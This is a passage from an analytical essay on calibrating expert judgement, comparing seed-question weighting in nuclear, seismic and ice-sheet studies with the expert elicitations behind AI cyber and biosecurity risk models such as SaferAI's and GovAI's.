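| Transfer through farm animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Doses from material inside the body | 6 | 55 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 15 | 0.0001 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
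| Late health effects | 8 | none available | – | – | – |

Most of these experts were badly calibrated. Of the 47 individual scores behind the table, only six reached 0.05, although the experts had typically received two days of training. In their 1999 guide, Cooke and Goossens attribute this to inexperience with expressing uncertainty as probabilities rather than to a lack of knowledge. Even if they are right, poor calibration is still a problem because a risk model needs the probabilities.

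Combining the experts' estimates helped a lot. The equal-weight combination scored at least 0.05 on four of the seven subjects with seed questions, and the performance-weighted combination did so on six. The second figure overstates the benefit of performance weighting, because the analysts set the weights using the same seed questions. In wet deposition, the weight was split among three experts who each scored 0.01 or lower, and their combination still scored 0.25.

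#### Plumes and deposition

The plume panel had the easiest subject. Its experts mostly used the same standard model for their medians and differed in how they chose the 5% and 95% values. Three earlier Dutch panels on plumes and dry deposition, with 24 to 36 seed questions each, also did well, scoring between 0.32 and 0.71 under either kind of weighting.

Dry deposition was harder. The experts estimated the speed at which radioactive material settles, defined as the rate at which it reaches a surface divided by its concentration in the air one metre above. Their estimates covered cities, meadows, forests and human skin, at two wind speeds and for particles of several sizes. In the NRC's 1995 report on the plume and deposition panels, one expert explains that published values range over about five orders of magnitude and that scientists cannot accurately predict even the median.

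The seed questions for dry deposition used 14 deposition speeds measured under different combinations of wind, particle size and surface from those the project needed. Thirteen of the 14 lay above the median of the equal-weight combination. If that median had been right, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. The panel had underestimated how fast the material settles, and averaging could not correct an error that most members shared. One expert had avoided the error, and performance weighting gave that expert all the weight. Without that expert, the performance-weighted score would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.05, so the good result depended on having invited the right specialist.

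#### Soil, animals and the body

The soil and plant panel was poorly calibrated. On one seed question the true value was 0.41, which was below all four experts' 90% ranges. The panel's calibration score on its 31 seeds was 0.0001, partly because the test gets stricter as the number of seeds grows. But when the analysts recalculated the scores as if there had been ten seeds, the performance-weighted combination still scored only 0.04 and the equal-weight one 0.01. Cooke and Goossens reviewed the seeds, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. Without seeds, the panel's estimates would have looked as trustworthy as any other panel's.

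The animal panel had only eight seeds, although the guide asks for at least ten per subject, and one expert answered just six of them. Three of its seven experts scored above 0.05, the best result of any panel, but this must be partly because eight questions are a weak test. The analysts found 55 seeds for doses inside the body, the most of any panel, but experts skipped many of them, and one answered only 28. The expert who scored 0.73 received 99% of the weight.

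#### Health effects

In the panel on early health effects, all seven experts had a calibration score of 0.0001, apparently the lowest the software of the time could report. Their weights therefore depended only on their information scores, so the classical model gave more weight to the experts with narrower ranges, even though all of them had been badly overconfident or wrong in some other way. The combination had a calibration score of 0.23, but its ranges were too wide to rule out much. Its information score of 0.22 corresponds roughly to a 90% range that covers three-fifths of the interval spanned by all the experts' answers.

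The panel on late health effects, which estimated cancers decades after exposure, chose the best kind of seed question, one about a future observation of the effect being estimated. Its seed questions were about the next round of follow-up results on survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. Those results were not due to be published until 2001, five years after the panel met, so the project had to give the experts equal weight without testing them. Their combined estimate of the lifetime risk of fatal cancer was 10.2% per gray, a unit of radiation dose, with a 90% range from 3.5% to 28.5%. Four existing estimates ran from 5% to 12%. The panel's much wider range may well reflect the uncertainty better, but there are no scores to support it.

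The guide gives no scores for the remaining panel, which dealt with radiation from material lying on the ground. Goossens and colleagues say its experts relied mostly on observations from Chernobyl and gave relatively narrow ranges. A test for overconfidence would have been especially useful for such a panel.

### The scores did not set the final weights

The project gave every expert equal weight when it prepared the distributions for the two computer programs. Goossens and colleagues attribute this to "programmatic reasons". Cooke and Goossens explain that the panels included experts from both sides of the Atlantic, and equal weights treated the two sides equally. They call this political consensus, because it settles who has influence without regard to who is right.

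On dry and wet deposition, the equal-weight combination had a calibration score of 0.001, so the project's official estimates on these subjects came from a method that had performed badly on the project's own seed questions. The performance-weighted versions remained available as an alternative analysis. The NRC later used the same elicitations to produce new ranges for its own use. Its stated purpose was to represent the experts' divergent opinions fairly while keeping the parameters physically possible, which again is a different aim from finding the most accurate expert.

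The usual contrast with AI therefore overstates what seed questions achieved in nuclear risk analysis. They showed which expert panels to distrust, which is valuable even if the experts are weighted equally, but they did not produce a field full of calibrated experts or determine the numbers in the final model.

### What made the good seeds possible

Cooke and Goossens's 1999 guide treats every elicitation question as a hypothetical experiment that is physically possible but too expensive, too slow or too dangerous to run. This makes seed questions easier to find, because a similar experiment may be feasible on a smaller scale. Scientists cannot safely release radioactive iodine over a city to see where it lands, but they can measure how fast harmless particles settle on a field of grass, and repeat the measurement on another day with a different wind. The results vary because the experimenters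 cannot control everything, so an expert can sensibly give a range for the next measurement.

The experiments also had to be unfamiliar to the experts. Specialists in a small field tend to know each other's results, so the analysts looked for unpublished data. The NRC thanks laboratories in Denmark, Britain, France and the Netherlands, including the Danish research centre at Risø and British Gas, for unpublished measurements. The project used these to train and score the plume and deposition experts. The guide advises analysts not to tell experts where a seed comes from until after the interviews. It also suggests that analysts should not know the answers themselves, presumably so that they can't reveal them.

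Often the seed is the same quantity as the target, measured at another distance, time or intensity. In a Dutch study of flood defences, analysts wanted to know how far measured water levels would depart from predicted ones when the water stood more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. Water that high is rare, so they used measurements at about 2 metres as seeds. They had 47, but several came from the same measuring station and tested the same judgement, so they scored the experts as if there had been ten. This is the effective number of seeds, the number of independent questions that would give as much information as a set of related ones.

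Experts who estimate well at one scale may not do so at another. Water at 3.5 metres presumably obeys the same physics as water at 2 metres, but it could overtop a bank and behave differently. According to the guide, there was no direct proof that experts who do well on seed questions from neighbouring subjects also do well on the target questions.

### The dispute over earthquake panels

The NRC's 1997 guidance on earthquake hazard, which engineers call SSHAC after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that wrote it, uses expert panels for a different purpose. The experts propose models, challenge each other's interpretations and revise their own. The analysts then try to represent the range of views among informed specialists in the whole field.

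Cooke and Goossens quote an example from the SSHAC guidance in which one member of a five-person panel holds an outlying view. Giving that expert a weight of one-fifth would suggest that a fifth of the field agrees. According to the guidance, if the view is much rarer, a weight of 1/100 might be right, even if the analysts consider the outlier just as credible as the others. SSHAC therefore allows unequal weights, but bases them on how common a view is. Aspinall notes that in practice, methods of this kind typically let the experts interact and then weight them equally.

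This is why seed scores don't fit naturally into the procedure. If the purpose is to describe what a scientific community believes, giving most of the weight to the one member who did well on 14 questions would misrepresent the community's beliefs.

Cooke and Goossens call this a census, and they consider agreement on a census the weakest kind of agreement a study can aim for. They want what they call rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a method before they see its result, and the method has to include a test against data. Anyone who later rejects the result must show what was wrong with the method. They ask their clients whether an expert who was overconfident and far off on the seed questions should have as much influence as one who was accurate and precise.

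The deposition panel is good evidence for their side, because even a perfect census of the eight experts' views would have reproduced the underestimate they shared. The evidence that discussion improves panels is also weak. Aspinall cites a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler, which found that methods based on interaction between experts did worse than simple mathematical combination. That finding counts against SSHAC's workshops, though not against its equal weights.

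SSHAC's defenders can reply that a seed score is only useful if the seeds resemble the targets, and a nuclear plant has to withstand shaking that its site may not experience in ten thousand years. Cooke and Goossens partly agree. They say that if an analyst cannot find seeds on which performance seems relevant to the targets, rational consensus is not possible and the analyst should fall back on a census or political consensus. How often that happens is still disputed, and the answer probably differs between parts of an earthquake model. Instruments constantly record how shaking from ordinary earthquakes weakens with distance, and those records would make reasonable seeds. No similar record exists for how often a particular fault produces its largest earthquake.

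### Whether any seed bore on reactor failure

The joint project's computer programs start from an assumed accident. The NRC says they estimate risk from "postulated frequencies and magnitudes of potential accidents", so the user supplies the frequency. None of the project's seed questions concerned that frequency, and none of the 45 panels in Cooke and Goossens's database dealt with the frequency of core damage. NUREG-1150 asked experts about some of the events that lead to core damage, such as the failure of the seals on a reactor's cooling pumps, but it had no seed questions.

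The nearest subjects in the database are leaking pipe joints and failing cranes at a Dutch chemical company, and the failure of underground gas pipelines. These failures are common enough to leave records, but core damage is too rare, so it raises the same difficulty as a single attack on a hospital. Suppose one expert estimates that core damage at a certain plant has a frequency of one in 1,000 per year, and another estimates one in 10,000. Over forty years, the first expects a 4% chance of an accident and the second 0.4%. The most likely outcome by far is no accident, which would do little to show whose estimate was better. Pooling data from many plants would help, but the plants differ in design and upkeep, and engineers change all of them after an accident at one.

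Nuclear analysts instead build the frequency up from the failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which they can count. When analysts ask experts about such failures, the procedures guide says they should describe a large imaginary population and ask for a count. For example, out of a million motor-driven pumps of a given power, how many would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous use? An expert can give 5%, 50% and 95% values for that number, and the analyst can convert them into failure rates. The guide says analysts should never ask for an expert's uncertainty about a probability, because it is unclear what observation would prove the expert right.

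The same wording would suit an AI risk model. An analyst could ask how many of 1,000 attackers of a stated skill would get into a certain kind of network. This makes the question clear but doesn't answer it. Pump makers can run a few hundred real pumps until they fail and use the result to answer a seed question, but analysts would have to find a comparable set of trials for attacks.

### Ice sheets to the year 2300

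Climate researchers have used seed questions to weight experts even when the forecasts reach centuries ahead. In the 2019 study *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 experts how much snow the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would gain, and how much ice they would lose through melting and flow into the sea. The experts answered for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under scenarios of 2°C and 5°C of warming. They also answered seed questions from their own field, and the researchers used the results to weight them. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that the ice sheet studies were very important in bringing this method into the climate debate.

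For 5°C of warming, the experts' combined estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of adding more than 178 centimetres. By 2200, there was a 5% chance of more than 7.5 metres. The upper estimate rises so steeply because instabilities in Antarctica could make the ice retreat much faster once they begin.

The ice-sheet study resembles the flood-defence study, since its seed questions and target questions concern the same subject on different scales. Satellites have tracked the mass of the ice sheets since the 1990s, so a glaciologist's judgement about the recent past can be tested. But the highest estimates for 2200 depend on a process that has barely started, if it has started at all. A glaciologist could know the recent record thoroughly and still be wrong about when the ice will become unstable.

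Some evidence suggests that calibration gets worse as experts look further ahead. Cooke and Goossens's 1999 guide describes a six-year study of Dutch weather forecasters, who predicted rain, visibility and wind for five successive six-hour periods. The forecasters rightly gave somewhat wider ranges for the later periods, but they were much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than beyond. The people and quantities were the same throughout, and the longest forecast was for little more than a day. The ice-sheet study had to assume that the experts who did best on its seed questions would also do best on questions about a time up to 280 years away.

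## How AI risk models obtain uplift and success probabilities

To estimate uplift, an expert needs to know what the AI system can do, which researchers usually specify with a test result. They ask the expert to suppose that an AI system exists that has passed a certain test, and then to estimate an attacker's chance of success, the number of attackers or the yearly risk of an epidemic. This lets experts consider systems that nobody has built yet, but each expert has to work out what a test score means for a real crime.

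### One step of one attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In their scenario, criminals send deceptive emails to staff at a large American company, get into its systems, install malicious software and steal data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the criminals develop and install the software once the emails have worked.

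The experts estimated the criminals' chance of success five times, once for each of five levels of AI capability. The levels came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed that it was the hardest puzzle the AI system could solve and that the criminals could use the system without restrictions. The researchers also told them that the chance of success without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

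The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts make their own estimates, discuss them and estimate again without having to agree, and the analyst averages the second set. The workshop took two hours, so for each puzzle the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to talk and two and a half to revise.

SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted. Two of those could not attend, and two more left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them after conversations confirmed that they had misread what they were asked, so the estimates for the harder puzzles come from five people. The exclusions were reasonable, but misreadings are easiest to spot when they produce odd answers, so an expert who misread the question and gave an unremarkable answer would probably have stayed in.

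On average, the experts thought the best AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated 40% to 65% for a system that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. The table gives each group's average final estimate for the first four puzzles, calculated from the individual answers the researchers published.

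| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that solves very hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. For the four-hour puzzle, Group A's average implies that AI adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success, while Group B's implies 8. A risk model using Group A's answer would therefore attribute about four times as much extra harm to AI as one using Group B's.

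Discussion also changed the panel's estimates. One member of Group A first gave 40% for the four-hour puzzle, then moved to 55% after hearing the other two say 55% and 60%. One member of Group B went from 75% to 30% for the easiest puzzle, which probably corrected a mistake. But because members discussed their estimates, the five final answers to the four-hour puzzle are closer to two independent opinions than to five. The researchers had put people from the same organisation in different groups, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to come from where they worked. With three people in one group and two in the other, it could easily come from who happened to speak first.

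Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Participants asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle once or every time. Some also said that working through the puzzles in order of difficulty made them want to raise their estimate each time.

### A complete risk model

Murray and colleagues used a longer version of this procedure for the nine cyber models that SaferAI published in December 2025. The scenarios range from amateurs who send deceptive emails to governments that steal secrets. Each model has four kinds of factor: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. The researchers split the success probability into steps, using a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 objectives. They took values for a world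 without AI from published statistics and case studies. One specialist reviewed each model, and the researchers usually accepted the specialist's suggested changes.

They then needed the value of each factor when attackers use AI. Human experts estimated these values for only one of the nine models, in which criminals lock the data of a small or medium-sized company and threaten to publish it. Language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates for the other eight. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

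The model had ten factors, and the experts considered five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert gave 50 estimates per round. Each estimate included the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest. Each expert therefore gave 200 numbers, along with written reasons, in each of two rounds. The work took weeks or months of part-time effort. To shorten it, the researchers did not ask about any step that succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could add little there.

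They also fixed some of the pilot's problems. An AI system now counted as able to solve a task if it succeeded more than nine times out of ten. For steps that depend on breaking into real software, they used a second benchmark, BountyBench, a set of 40 flaws that companies had paid outside researchers to find. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters in several of the scenarios, so the experts had to guess how a system that was good at hacking puzzles would do at other parts of an attack.

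#### What the ranges describe

Analysts could score answers in this format on seed questions. However, the experts' ranges described their uncertainty about the average success rate over many attacks, and Cooke and Goossens's 1999 guide tells analysts never to ask that kind of question.

Experts' ranges for the average loss also leave out rare disasters. Most attacks cause modest losses and a few cause enormous ones, so an expert can be fairly sure of the usual loss and still underestimate the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when harm is distributed this way, and recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

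#### Combining the answers

The researchers first turned each expert's four numbers into a probability distribution, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For each draw, the computer picked one of the nine experts at random, took a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get a figure for yearly harm. Repeating this many times showed the spread of possible results. Each expert was equally likely to be picked, so this is a form of equal weighting.

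Taking all the factors from the same expert changes the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 20% chance. Their figures imply 5 and 200 successful attacks a year, an average of about 103. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each factor, it would sometimes pair one expert's attempts with the other's success rate, and the average would be 550 attempts times 12.5%, or about 69. Experts who are pessimistic about one factor are often pessimistic about others, and the researchers' method keeps that pattern.

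The human panel's combined distribution was very lopsided, with at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes below the mean. Expected harm therefore depended heavily on the experts who gave the highest upper values. Under equal weights, the analyst cannot tell whether those experts were the best or the worst informed on the panel.

For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates imply more harm with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Most of these figures are based on the language models' estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

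#### Why counts vary more than probabilities

The nine experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and amounts of damage than about the probability of success at each step. One likely reason is that probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate. Counts have no such limit, so 200 criminals could become 400, or 20,000 if the AI system makes the crime easy enough for beginners.

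Disagreement about counts also grew as the assumed AI system became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think this pattern partly reflects real uncertainty about what solving advanced tasks implies for actual attacks, but they add that the upper limit on probabilities could explain it by itself. If so, the narrower spread for probabilities is not evidence that experts know them better. Small differences also compound when a model multiplies many steps together. The researchers calculated how much each of the four kinds of factor contributed to the uncertainty about total harm, and no single kind stood out.

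Counts may also be harder to judge. Someone who defends networks for a living sees how attackers get past defences and where they fail, but has much less evidence about how many people would take up extortion if it became easier.

Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value the researchers had supplied for the case without AI, and seems to have overlooked the supplied figure. Another gave the same estimate for all five benchmark tasks, which may have been careless, but is also what an expert should do if they think the benchmark is uninformative about the factor. Seed questions could have helped to distinguish these two explanations, because a careless expert would probably have done badly on them too.

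### The yearly risk of an epidemic

Asking about every factor separately shows where experts disagree, but it takes a lot of their time. Researchers can instead ask for the overall risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI systems could do.

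The median specialist gave an unconditional probability of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. In the second case, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

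The uplift in a risk model should include only the risk that the AI capability causes, but the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% also reflects what forecasters infer from that capability. A forecaster who learns that AI has passed the virology test may also conclude that AI is progressing quickly in general, and so may expect better vaccines or more dangerous design tools.

OpenAI's o3 model has already met this condition by matching the virologists, much sooner than most participants expected. If the specialists meant what they said, their median forecast for 2028 should now be closer to 1.5%, before allowing for safeguards. That doesn't show that 1.5% is right, and the outcome in 2028 will hardly help. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so it would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by twenty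 to one.

The choice of the median also affects the result. If five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 2.3%, nearly eight times as high. SaferAI's simulation behaves like the average, because it draws the expert with the highest estimate a fifth of the time. The median protects against a careless or extreme answer, but it also discards the high estimate of an expert who has good reason to worry, and that estimate could account for most of the expected harm.

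#### Converting a trial result into deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks a similar risk into parts. Righetti, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, considers a narrower scenario in which one to five people, acting without the direction of a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

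The model has six parameters. Righetti estimates four of them separately for three groups (biologists with doctorates, science graduates, and everyone else): how many people there are, what share could make such a virus, what share the authorities would stop, and what share would try in a given year. The other two are the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

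In the hypothetical test result, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and an expert panel judges that AI systems can help write satisfactory attack plans. The trial result directly sets one cell of the model, raising the share of capable science graduates from about 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubles the share of capable biologists, multiplies the share among everyone else by ten, and doubles the rate at which people outside biology would try. These changes are plausible, but the trial would not have measured them, so even a perfect trial would leave much of the uplift in the model to judgement.

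Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The table compares these estimates with Righetti's and with those of the median specialist in the other survey. Ranges, where available, cover 90% of the probability.

| Who estimated | Event | Supposed AI capability | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
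| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | Ten points more science graduates can synthesise influenza, and help with planning | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | Same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

All three rows show a five- to sevenfold rise. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the events are different, the Forecasting Research Institute helped run both surveys, and people who review a report are likely to adopt some of its way of thinking.

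The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's range for the world without the AI capability reaches 1.4%, which is above the central estimate for the world with it. The comparison still has some value because most of the uncertain parameters appear in both worlds. If twice as many people would attempt an attack as Righetti assumed, both figures double and the ratio between them stays the same. The model may therefore be a better guide to how much AI multiplies the risk than to how large the risk is.

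Some decisions, though, depend on the size of the risk. Righetti's central estimates imply about 12,000 extra deaths a year, worth roughly $100 billion. OpenAI uses $100 billion as its threshold for "severe harm", and Righetti concludes that this AI capability would meet it. The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's estimates by the standards of this field, but they imply only 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion by the same conversion, which is below the threshold.

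### Computer worms

GovAI's most recent elicitation concerns computer worms, malicious programs that spread between machines by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They argue that the main barrier to such attacks is the difficulty of finding and exploiting a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without any action by the victim. They asked survey respondents what would happen if a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to find and exploit such a flaw with three months of full-time work.

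They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they need the chance that its members are able to launch a damaging worm in the next year, and the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives the class's probability of an attack, p. Then

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4) × (1 − p5)

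and expected damage is this chance multiplied by the damage from one attack. If the chance is 20% and an attack would cost $10 billion, expected damage is $2 billion a year. The calculation covers only the first attack, because a major worm might lead companies to improve their security or lead other attackers to copy it, and both effects are hard to model.

The formula treats the classes as independent, which is doubtful. If each of the five classes has a 10% chance of attacking, the formula gives a 41% chance of at least one attack. If they all depend on the same AI system and succeed or fail together, the chance could be as low as 10%. For example, both 2017 attacks used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, so different attackers gained the same ability at the same time.

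Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and ran the main survey twice. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters answered again, but only 4 experts did. The respondents estimated ability and willingness. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves, reasoning that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without using the model.

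According to the risk model, the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. In the direct estimates, the capability roughly tripled the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and it raised median expected damage from all worms two- to fivefold. These estimates date from when AI systems were good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better at exploiting them in 2026. They do not think any publicly available system had met their condition when they wrote, but they could not rule out that a version of Mythos without safeguards would.

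The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed widely about its parts, especially how willing states are to launch worms and how capable middle-ranking attackers are. This is a problem for estimates of uplift, because experts who agree on the present risk can disagree about how much AI would increase it. Suppose one expert thinks that a class of attackers has a 10% chance of being able to launch a worm and a 50% chance of being willing, while another thinks the reverse. Both get a 5% chance of an attack today. If AI makes every attacker able to launch a worm, the first expert's estimate rises to 50% and the second's to 10%.

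### What the studies used in place of seed scores

All of these panels took either the equally weighted average or the median of the experts' answers. The researchers had other ways to make the estimates more trustworthy, most of which protect against a particular kind of mistake.

In their paper on SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues describe giving the experts forecasting advice and some simple calibration exercises, in which people practise attaching probabilities to their answers. Superforecasters then questioned the experts' reasoning during the discussion. Such practice can teach people what a 90% range means. But most experts in the joint European and American nuclear project were badly calibrated even after training, so training alone is a poor reason to trust an expert's ranges.

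Murray and colleagues also tested one of the specialists who reviewed their figures for the world without AI. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three false values. The researchers had raised the probability of one step from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. They had raised another from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer called a little high. They had cut the third from 90% to 25%, and the reviewer thought the step would not be much of an obstacle to attackers.

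Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cyberattacks. The test does suggest that a specialist won't accept just any number, but it used only one reviewer, and the warning made the task easier than an ordinary review. A reviewer who questions most numbers will also catch every false one, so the result depends on how many of the nine genuine values the reviewer disputed too. The suggestion of 60% may have been the reviewer's own view, or the false 85% may have pulled it up from something nearer 50%. Above all, the test counts the team's original estimate as the right answer. It therefore measures whether two sets of people agree about a world without AI, and doesn't measure how well anyone judges uplift.

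For the worm survey, Halstead and Righetti tested their questions on a few experts and superforecasters, and revised them twice after seeing how people understood them. They gave respondents a 16-page summary of their research but left out their own probabilities to avoid anchoring the answers. SaferAI's pilot shows why testing questions is worthwhile, since it lost two of its seven complete sets of answers to misreadings.

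Comparing experts' direct estimates of the overall risk with the figure calculated from their estimates of its parts can reveal a badly built model. If the model leaves out an important way for an attack to happen, respondents who know about it can include it in their direct estimates, and the two results will differ. In the worm survey, both methods gave a large increase. But the same people answered both sets of questions, so a shared mistaken belief would affect both results.

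Superforecasters are the only participants whom the researchers chose for their scores on resolved questions, so their record resembles a set of answers to seed questions. However, the resolved questions were mostly about geopolitics, and under the classical model, seed questions should come from the same field as the target questions. The researchers also used the record only to decide whom to invite. Superforecasters on the panel counted equally, however strong their records were.

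#### Comparing uncertainty with disagreement

The check that comes closest to a calibration score uses only the experts' own answers. Murray and colleagues reasoned that experts whose answers are far from the rest of the group's should be less sure of them, unless they know something the others don't. For each of the nine experts in the December study, they calculated the rank correlation, across questions, between the width of the expert's range and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group's average. A correlation of 1 means the expert's ranges were consistently wider on questions where they disagreed more with the group, and a correlation near 0 means the width of the ranges was unrelated to the disagreement.

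The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts evidently allowed for the possibility that the others were right, and some did not. Murray and colleagues suggest that those who did not may be systematically overconfident or underconfident. They note that the correlations do not measure accuracy, because all nine experts could be far from the truth.

The nuclear panel on dry deposition shows how badly the check could mislead. The one expert who avoided the panel's shared error would have been an outlier against the group's average. The check would have counted that expert's confidence as a fault unless they had given wide ranges wherever the group was wrong.

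The correlation also has two technical problems. The experts gave their final estimates after a discussion, which tends to bring estimates closer together, so an expert's distance from the group partly reflects how readily they give way to others. Estimates of damage in dollars have much wider ranges, and differ much more between experts, than probabilities between 0 and 1. Unless the researchers first put the answers on a common scale, mixing the two kinds of question would produce a positive correlation between range width and distance from the group, even for an expert who never considered what anyone else thought.

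Murray and colleagues accept that comparing estimates with other estimates cannot rule out a shared mistake. They hope to use their risk models to predict the results of uplift trials, and to publish those predictions before the trials take place. They think this may be the least noisy evidence they can get. They also expect one of their models to predict a rise in extortion attacks per criminal group large enough for security companies to notice. But AI systems and attackers' habits change at the same time, so it is hard to attribute such a rise to any one level of AI capability.

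## Which AI questions resolve soon enough to score experts

AI questions have to meet six conditions before an analyst can use them as seeds. The analyst must have the answers, or be sure of getting them, while the experts do not have them. The experts must be unable to look the answers up before they reply. The questions should resemble the target question in both subject and the kind of judgement they take. Each answer has to be a quantity, so "Will an AI system pass this test by June?" would become "What will the best score on this test be in June?" The answers have to arrive before the risk model is out of date. There have to be at least ten such questions, and preferably fifteen or more.

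How soon seed questions must resolve depends on the risk model. SaferAI's cyber models cover about the next 12 months, according to Murray and colleagues, so seed questions that took a year to resolve would provide weights for the experts' estimates just as those estimates went out of date. Late answers would still have some use if the same experts worked on the next version, because calibration scores apply to the experts rather than to one set of estimates.

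A seed question can also be about an existing but unpublished measurement, like those the nuclear plume panel used, so that it resolves as soon as the expert has answered. AI research produces many such measurements, because developers test models before releasing them and researchers can take months to write up a trial. Analysts can also run a new model on a benchmark themselves, keep the results private, ask the panel to estimate them, and score the panel the same day.

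### Benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz did something like this with language models in place of human experts. They collected the BountyBench scores of several AI agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them act on a computer. For each agent in turn, they hid its scores and had a language model estimate them.

The questions were harder than they sound. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) tests AI agents on detecting a new flaw, exploiting a specific flaw and patching a specific flaw. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, detected 5% of the flaws, exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5%. A simpler agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 detected none, exploited 55% and patched 50%. Anyone who inferred from the similar exploit scores that the two agents were about equally good would have been badly wrong about patching. Ten agents with three scores each would make thirty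 questions, though not thirty independent ones.

These scores were on a public website, so human experts could have looked them up, and a language model's training data may have included them. To score a human panel, the analyst needs unpublished results. *ExploitBench* (2026) shows how informative such results can be. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and records how far an AI system gets towards a working attack. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, reached the top level on 18 of the 41. None of the eight public models in the test did. An expert who had seen only the public scores would have had to judge a system they could not use, and AI risk models require similar judgments.

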